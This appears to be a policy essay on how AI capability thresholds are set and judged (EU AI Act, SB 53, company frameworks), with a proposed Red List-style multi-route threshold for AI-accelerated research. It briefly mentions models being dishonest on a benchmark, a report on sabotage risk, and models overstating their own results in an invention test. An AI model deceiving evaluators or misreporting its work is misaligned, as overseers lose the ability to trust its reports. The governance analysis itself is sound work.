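A category could require someone to make a decision without dictating what they decide. Canada's nine-month limit does this. The IUCN's objections to automatic bans don't apply to it, because the government can still consider the cause of the decline and the likely effect of each measure. For the pipistrelle, the 2004 recovery plan could have named a population level at which the minister had to approve captive breeding or publish reasons for refusing. Canada's experience also suggests that the deadline should run from the date of the assessment, so that the people who have to decide can't postpone its start.

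## How AI capability thresholds are set and judged today

Laws that single out the most advanced AI models do so mainly by training compute. The safety frameworks of the companies that build these models describe dangerous abilities in words, and the companies use tests, trials and expert opinion to judge whether a model has them. The criticism that AI thresholds rest on a single measure therefore applies more to the laws than to the companies' frameworks, and even the European law has a second way to single out a model.

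### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. These developers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Under Article 51, the EU presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

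California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main requirement, to publish and follow a safety framework, applies only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that fines can reach $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

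A developer can estimate the compute of an ordinary language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It is over the European line and under the Californian one.

Training compute is a useful measure because developers know it before the model exists, they can calculate it easily, and there is little room to argue about it. But it is only loosely related to danger.

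Training methods improve, so the same ability needs less compute each year. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the example of a year in which methods become three times as efficient. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below both legal thresholds.

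A model's ability also depends on how much computing it does in use, after training. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated corporate network. With training compute unchanged, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A tool that designs proteins may need far less training compute than a chatbot and still be more useful for altering a pathogen. The thresholds can raise false alarms too, since a developer can use a great deal of compute to train a mediocre model.

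### The EU's other grounds

The European Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class without the compute presumption. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and Annex XIII of the Act lists seven things it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
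- the kinds of input and output, for example biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model can work
- the model's reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

This list resembles the Red List's criteria, but no single item is enough to classify a model, and nearly all of them lack a threshold. The exception is market reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission weighs the items together, so a developer can't work out a model's classification in advance the way a Red List assessor can for a species.

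The EU's compute threshold is easier to apply than its other grounds for designation. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Crossing it creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest by arguing that its model poses no such risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold under Annex XIII, but it has to build the case itself, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. California's law has no comparable way to cover a model below 10²⁶ operations.

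### Dangerous abilities in words

Company thresholds mostly describe what a model could help someone do. Biology is the best risk to compare because the three leading American developers all have a threshold for it. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the versions Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

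| Developer and version | Who gets the help | How much help | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" | Making and using chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | "Novice" actors | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
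| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Reference scenarios involving weapons of mass destruction |

All three policies describe roughly the same danger, but they define it with the words "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" rather than a number like the Red List's 2,500 mature individuals. They also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools of 2021, so its baseline does not rise as newer AI becomes common. A developer that compared each model with the best one already on the market could find little added risk every time, even if the total risk kept growing.

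OpenAI's policy has a threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's does not. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework required. That month Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic limited access to the model, although no threshold in its policy required this. Anterola and colleagues use the two releases to argue for a shared minimum.

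Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, and they are based on what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Still, a reader of most frameworks can't predict what the company would decide about a particular model.

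### Where a threshold already contains "or"

Several company thresholds can already be met in more than one way. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks applies if a model automates complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI's Critical level for biology applies if a model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it completes the whole engineering process without human help.

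Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to the build of a Red List criterion. The company considers it met in either of two situations:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation.

The second situation requires three conditions to hold together. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. A doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from compute and better methods combined, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

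These alternatives only partly resemble the Red List's. OpenAI lists different abilities, each dangerous in itself, and still has to judge each one from whatever evidence exists. The Red List's alternatives are mostly different kinds of evidence about one risk, extinction, so assessors can still evaluate a species without a population count.

### Thresholds that rest on one score

Few developers have tied a threshold to a single benchmark. The coding start-up Magic came close in its 2024 policy. It would adopt a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities once its models reached 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, though it could use its private benchmarks instead. In 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, used one score to judge the risk of losing control of a model. It would accept a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on the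 MASK benchmark.

Anyone can check a rule based on a test score, unlike one that depends on a phrase such as "significantly help". But a programming score is weak evidence of a model's ability in biology, and a model can be honest on one set of questions and deceptive elsewhere. The developer can also raise the score by training the model on similar questions, without making it safer in use.

The larger companies have moved away from fixed tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations named in advance. In October 2024 the company began requiring instead an argument, based on all the available evidence, that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility,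 which is that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

### Safeguards without a verdict

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous biological content and better security against theft. It applied them provisionally because it could not show that the model was below its biology threshold, although it had not established that the model had crossed it. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025, while writing that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold.

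Both decisions follow the precautionary attitude the IUCN asks of its assessors. Google DeepMind reached a firmer conclusion in November 2025, when it judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its biology threshold.

Anthropic's trials show why a verdict was difficult. People planned biological work with and without the model, and Anthropic compared their scores. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The second figure was just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Its testers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the rise and the dip could both be chance. A Red List assessor would enter a range, and any reasonable range around 1.97 would include 2.

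Leading models score about 52% on a written test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22% for human experts. But doing well on such questions doesn't show that a model could help a novice finish the laboratory work. An earlier controlled trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with the AI of the time and plans made with the internet alone.

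Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its preset levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

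Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to urge governments and rivals to act. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed one, it had enough reason to take precautions itself, but this was a weak basis for urging others to act and did not persuade them.

Anthropic met a similar problem with AI research. In the same month, it decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The old policy required a report on the risk of sabotage by a model once that model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic wrote the report anyway. When the required action takes little enough effort, a developer can take it without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold.

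### Changing the wording after a model has met it

Anthropic's higher biology threshold covers help with new weapons that could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. In early 2026, a model met this threshold if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams. Anterola and colleagues report that in April, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 and many existing models already met this criterion if it was read literally. The company thought the literal reading didn't capture the risk it cared about, and classified Opus 4.7 as below the threshold.

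In May the company rewrote the threshold. To meet it, a model now has to be able to stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The new version is clearer and probably closer to the danger it is meant to catch. It is also harder to meet, and the company adopted it after its models had arguably met the old one.

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Suppose progress on some index has never exceeded 10 points a year, and would now slow to 4 without AI tools but stays at 10 with them. Under the April wording, the company could have considered the rate doubled, because it is two and a half times what it would be without AI. The July wording also compares the rate with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and by that comparison it has not doubled. Anthropic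 argues that a steady rate does not show the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. But a steady rate could still mean that AI is doing most of the research, which is a reason for concern about oversight.

Anthropic keeps a public log of such changes, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both new thresholds. This disclosure helps, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. But without fixed numbers like the Red List's, outsiders can't check whether a reworded threshold still represents the same level of risk.

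### A threshold met on expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

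A day earlier, the company had reported that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the later one is about where the company's research is heading, and the policy accepts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

There is good reason to accept expectations, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waited for them would act late. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. Measurements of the speed-up were also close to the threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

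The IUCN also accepts projections, as it did for the emperor penguin, but Red List assessors have to document them so that others can challenge them. Anthropic's filing, as Zinner points out, omits which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when, so outsiders know the company's conclusion but not most of the forecast behind it.

It is also unclear how much difference the verdict makes. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. Its own plans for this threshold include logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and ambitious security research. An outside review is compulsory if a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out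 information readers would need to judge it. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy commits the company to delays only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The threshold therefore does not by itself require a pause.

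### Tiers and safety margins in the EU Code

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025. Developers who follow it define tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the developer can use other criteria but has to justify them.

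The developer also describes the safeguards each tier will require and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It can give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. Few rules in AI governance explicitly provide for a range.

When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to add a safety margin for abilities that improve after testing, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and safeguards that users may get around. Suppose a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous when it completes 60% of a set of tasks. If better tools might add 10 points after release and the tests might understate its ability by another 5, the developer should act when the model scores 45%.

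The Code sets no figure for the margin, and Anthropic's experience suggests why. Its 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer, so that testing would give warning well before a larger model reached a dangerous level. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and it dropped the number because nobody could predict abilities precisely enough to justify one. A margin based on judgement can and should be larger for a poorly tested model, but a developer in a hurry can also choose a small one.

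### Proposals for a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' wording into thresholds that outsiders could check, with a common minimum that any company could exceed. They treat misuse and automated research differently, and they decline to give a number for biology.

For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm per success (h). They do this with and without AI and add up the differences:

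added harm = Σ (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI)

They then multiply the total by a factor for how widely people can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher for freely downloadable models. A model can therefore be acceptable to release to a few vetted customers but not to the public.

One estimate is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion to the roughly $500 billion lost to cybercrime worldwide each year. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access. The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, where it describes a single catastrophe rather than a yearly total, so it is only a rough benchmark.

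Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses. The starting figure alone could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they did not carry the other uncertainties through to the result, which the IUCN's fuzzy method would do. They also left out the ways AI helps defenders. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from phishing and other simple attacks, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the figure.

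The proposed minimum threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model can complete all 32 steps of the network attack at least sometimes, using no more than 100 million tokens. No model did this before 2026. This is the lowest of a planned series of thresholds, and it rests on a single test.

To guard against a fluke, the proposal requires the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. With the exact method it uses, a single success puts the bound above zero, so the condition adds no protection. The test is also likely to miss a real capability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95¹⁰), and ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%. Running more attempts would help more than changing the formula.

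### Why biology gets no number

The researchers split a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Some stages can be completed by more than one route, which raises the odds. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

The evidence needed to fill in this structure doesn't exist. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can estimate success rates from past cases. Expert estimates can replace the missing data but can't be checked against real outcomes. No current test combines coverage of the whole process, room for higher scores and validation by others. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a threshold that could be used once experts have estimated each stage. It would be crossed if AI raised the probability of success by more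 than some factor, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios.

Choosing that percentile is a strong value judgement, because it means acting when there is a 10% chance that the increase is larger than the limit. By the simple reading of risk tolerance used earlier for the Red List, this implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, compared with at most one and a half times at the IUCN's recommended settings. For a possible pandemic, a miss may well be more than nine times as bad.

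The proposal would count only improvements at the difficult physical and practical stages, on the grounds that better planning alone doesn't change the overall chance. But the formula multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Help with planning makes little difference only if people would nearly always have planned successfully without it, and the researchers would have to show that this is true of novices.

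### A speed test for AI research

For automated AI research, nobody can yet model the routes to harm, so the proposal measures the rate of progress instead:

1. Score a company's leading models on an index that combines many benchmarks.
2. Fit a baseline rate from a fixed earlier period, such as 2018 to 2024.
3. Compare recent progress with the baseline. The company crosses the threshold if it has moved at least five times as fast over at least three months.

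The baseline period has to stay fixed. If it moved forward each year, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the company might never reach the threshold.

The trial case is Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4. The model is well below the proposed threshold.

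The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic uses a factor of two. The researchers reconcile the two factors by comparing the extra progress each implies. A year at double speed adds one extra year of normal progress, as do three months at five times normal speed, since 4 × 3/12 = 1.

The two rules are equivalent only for those exact periods. A company that worked at double speed for three years would gain three extra years of progress without ever reaching the factor of five. Mythos Preview's 2.66 would already exceed Anthropic's factor of two if the pace lasted and automation was the cause. The proposed minimum is therefore much weaker than Anthropic's existing rule, though a weaker minimum may be necessary for all three companies to accept it.

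The test also detects an acceleration only after it has begun, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. The index can't show whether AI caused the speed-up or the company just bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that much faster progress calls for more caution whatever its cause, because every other risk would arrive sooner.

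## A capability threshold built on the Red List pattern

The three leading American developers each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, since faster research would bring every other danger closer. A regulator could rewrite that threshold on the pattern of the Red List, so that meeting any one of several criteria would be enough to trigger it. The version below is an illustration with invented cut-offs, and no company or public body has adopted it.

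The threshold applies to a company, because the speed of research depends on all its people and systems together. A company meets the threshold "AI substantially speeds up AI research" if it meets at least one of these routes:

| Route | Cut-off | How to measure it | Weakest evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Progress at least twice as fast as in a fixed baseline period, unless the company shows that something other than AI explains most of the increase | One capability index with a fixed list of benchmarks, covering all the company's leading models, released or not, over 12 months | Estimated |
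| Unaided work | AI agents complete at least 50% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | A random sample of the company's own tasks, with a fixed mix of task types and outside graders | Estimated |
| Level and trend | At least 30% on the same measure, and at least 1.5 times the share of a year or less before | Two samples, drawn and graded in the same way | Estimated for the level, inferred for the trend |
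| Invention | A model finds a training method with at least half the gain of a recent human method it has never seen | A fixed budget for experiments; outsiders rerun the result | Observed |
| Risk model | At least a 10% probability that AI will make progress five times as fast as the baseline within a year | A published model with a range for every input | Projected |

The pace route works like criterion A, which is based on the rate of decline, whatever the size of the population. The level and trend route copies criterion C, under which a moderately small population qualifies only if it is also shrinking. All five routes use different kinds of evidence about the same thing, so a company can be assessed even if one of the tests is missing.

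### How the cut-offs compare

The 50% cut-off for unaided work has a simple rationale. If agents do a share *s* of the work without taking up anyone's time, and the rest takes as long as before, researchers' output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

At an unaided share of 50%, researchers' output doubles, but progress doesn't, because researchers also need computing power for experiments and training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work roughly 4 to 9 times for a company's models to improve twice as fast. By the formula, that would take an unaided share of 75 to 89%.

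The cut-off for unaided work is therefore much easier to meet than the cut-off for pace. The Red List may have a similar mismatch between its criteria, which the IUCN defends by arguing that a criterion using only part of the information should be more cautious. That defence works here too, provided a false alarm does the company little harm.

### Which evidence counts

The threshold uses the Red List's grades of evidence. Lines of code, spending on AI and staff opinions are in different units from research progress, so they count only as "suspected" evidence, which is too weak for any of the five routes.

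This excludes calculations like Kwa's (2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. The conclusion may well be right, but a company shouldn't change status because of it.

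Staff surveys have similar problems. In February 2026, Anthropic cited one as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It considered the survey weak because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The unaided-work route requires a random sample because even an experiment can give too weak a result if the wrong people take part. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. A year later, METR (2026) believed that AI had become more helpful but couldn't tell by how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

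### One imaginary company

Published findings can supply the evidence for four of the routes. They concern different companies and models, so they can't show whether any real company meets the threshold. We can still see how the rule works by imagining that a single company produced all of them.

- **Pace.** For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result: since October 2025, Anthropic's score on its capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.
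- **Unaided work.** According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them in October, up from 23% in March.
- **Invention.** The research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results, which is a good reason to have outsiders rerun them.

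Anterola and colleagues considered it not yet feasible to model how automated research would lead to harm. The threshold's risk-model route would therefore have no model for now, and would probably start out like criterion E, which assessors seldom use.

| Route | Finding | Cut-off | Result | Finding as a multiple of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 1.9 times the baseline | 2 times | Not met | 0.95 |
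| Unaided work | 46% | 50% | Not met | 0.92 |
| Level and trend | 46%, doubled in seven months | 30%, up by half | Met | 1.33 |
| Invention | 15% | 50% | Not met | 0.30 |
| Risk model | None | 10% | Can't be applied | – |

For level and trend, the last column gives the weaker of the two conditions.

Under the any-one rule, the company meets the threshold because its agents already do a good part of the work and are improving quickly. A regulator that relied on pace alone, unaided work alone or invention alone would have concluded that the company did not meet the threshold. The four multiples average 0.88, which is also below the threshold.

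A worse fault of the average is that it depends on which tests are run. If nobody had run the invention test, the average would be 1.07, and the company would meet the threshold because of a missing result. A company could therefore lower its average by adding a hard test that its models were sure to fail. Under the any-one rule, failing an extra test doesn't affect whether the company meets the threshold.

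The any-one rule may still have given the wrong answer. In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. If the two-to-four-hour tasks take up only half of researchers' time, completing 46% of them raises output by about 30%, and the listing could be a false alarm. The result also depends on the invented cut-offs, since no route would be met with a level of 50% instead of 30%.

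### When the range includes the cut-off

These results use best estimates, but METR's 95% confidence interval for pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The Red List's risk tolerance offers a way to choose a value from that range. Higher figures are more worrying here, so in the simplified version used earlier, a tolerance of 0 gives the upper bound and 0.5 gives the best estimate.

| Risk tolerance | Figure compared with 2 | Pace route |
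|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.08 | Met |
| 0.45 | 1.99 | Not met |
| 0.49 | 1.92 | Not met |

The result changes at about 0.44, which is within the IUCN's recommended range of 0.40 to 0.49, so two assessors could both follow the recommendation and reach different results. A regulator would have to fix one value in advance and publish the range with the verdict.

The range also matters to readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible,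 but it made an estimate very close to 2 seem clearly below it.

Adding a lower level could make the exact cut-off matter less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. If a lower level began at 1.5 times the baseline pace, METR's whole confidence interval would fall within it. The company would then have to take some precautions while people argued about the difference between 1.9 and 2.

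### A verdict of "not determined"

The Data Deficient category needs adapting before a threshold can use it. A single threshold has only two outcomes, so every range that included the cut-off would seem to justify "not determined", and a company near the cut-off might never get a verdict. It is better to let the risk tolerance settle those cases and keep "not determined" for companies with too little usable evidence:

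1. The verdict is "met" if the company meets any route on evidence of the required grade.
2. It is "not met" only if assessors could apply at least three routes, including pace, and the company met none of them.
3. Otherwise, it is "not determined".

The imaginary company's verdict then depends on what it hands over.

| Evidence supplied | Any-one rule | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All the findings | Met | 0.88, not met |
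| All except the invention test | Met | 1.07, met |
| All except the March figure for unaided work | Not met | 0.72, not met |
| Pace and invention only | Not determined | 0.63, not met |
| Growth in code and a staff survey only | Not determined | No usable figure |

In the third row, the company escapes the threshold by withholding the March figure, which removes the evidence of a trend, even though three routes remain usable. The regulator could close this loophole by requiring a sample every six months and refusing a "not met" verdict to any company that skipped one.

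While it is unknown whether a company has met the threshold, a sensible default is for it to act as if it had, but only with safeguards it could easily reverse later, such as detailed logs of AI development, tighter security and an outside review. Anthropic did something similar when it added safeguards to Opus 4 without establishing that the model had crossed the company's biology threshold.

The company could have 90 days to supply the missing evidence. METR's assessment took 11 weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so 90 days is tight but feasible. If the company missed the deadline, its status would become "met by default". This separate label would keep readers from mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of a speed-up, a problem shared by proposals to count every Data Deficient species as threatened.

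This is stricter than the Red List, where a species can remain Data Deficient indefinitely. The difference is justified because the company holds most of the evidence and can usually collect the rest, whereas no one may know where to look for a hummingbird known from a single skin. A company that benefited from "not determined" would have little reason to measure anything. But the rule would be unfair if the delay were not the company's fault, for example if no qualified reviewer was available. The regulator could allow one extension if the reviewer confirmed that the company had provided everything requested.

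The threshold needs a rule for secret evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If secret evidence never counted, companies could get a "not determined" verdict by keeping everything secret, but if it always counted, nobody outside could check the result. As a compromise, it could count if an independent reviewer had seen it and published its grade, the resulting range and any serious alternative reading.

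### Quick to apply, slow to lift

As on the Red List, the company would move up at once and down only after a waiting period. The Red List's five years is too long for an industry that releases new models every few months, so suppose the company must go one year without meeting the conditions of any route.

A company whose pace reached 2.1 in March and fell to 1.8 in June would keep its status until at least the following June. Without this rule, its status could change with each model. Anterola and colleagues put Mythos Preview at 2.66 times the baseline rate when they compare it with Opus 4.5, but at 3.29 times when they compare it with Opus 4.6, which was released only 61 days before Mythos.

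The regulator could correct a mistaken verdict without the wait, and the public record should separate real changes from those that only reflect new knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR included recent unreleased models, though nothing had sped up between the two calculations. Red List assessors would record such a change as non-genuine, as they would the discovery of a subpopulation that surveyors had missed.

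### One model, two scores

How a model is tested can affect its score more than which model is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, and Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

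With a cut-off of 80%, Astra would be over the threshold on the adapted setup and under it on the standard one. Its rank against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 would also depend on the setup. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is higher than Astra's standard score and lower than its adapted one.

The right setup depends on the purpose. To track progress, assessors need one setup for all models, just as the IUCN requires one grid for area of occupancy even when a better map exists. To find out what a model can do for its developer, they should use the developer's best setup. A regulator could therefore require the standard setup for measuring pace and the developer's best setup for measuring unaided work and invention.

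The estimates of pace vary even more, depending on what goes into them:

| Measurement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 |
| The same estimate before METR added recent unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's index under METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | 7.1 |

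The last figure uses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed set of the company's own code in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year.

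If the pace route used loss with the same cut-off of 2, the imaginary company's result would be more than three times the cut-off. But a cut-off applies only to the measure it was set for, and nobody knows how much faster research would be after a doubling on this scale. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss that does not appear in two capability indices. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use a long output.

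Loss can also fail to reflect an improvement at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss even though o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

A fixed protocol has its own weakness, because a benchmark can't register further progress once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. A pace route based on it would then give false reassurance. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. In the title of their METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When assessors replace a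 test, they should also run older models on the new one so that they can recalculate the baseline.

### Harder to game, easier to argue about

A company that wants to avoid the threshold has a reason to look less capable than it is. If the threshold uses a single metric, the company can hold that metric down while improving in other ways. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as a commitment by each company not to cross a limit until it can better understand and monitor its models.

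Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic's concerns include that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Under the five-route rule, gains from reinforcement learning would show up in pace and unaided work, and a model that found a better training method would count under invention. To avoid triggering the threshold, a company would have to look weak on all five routes at once.

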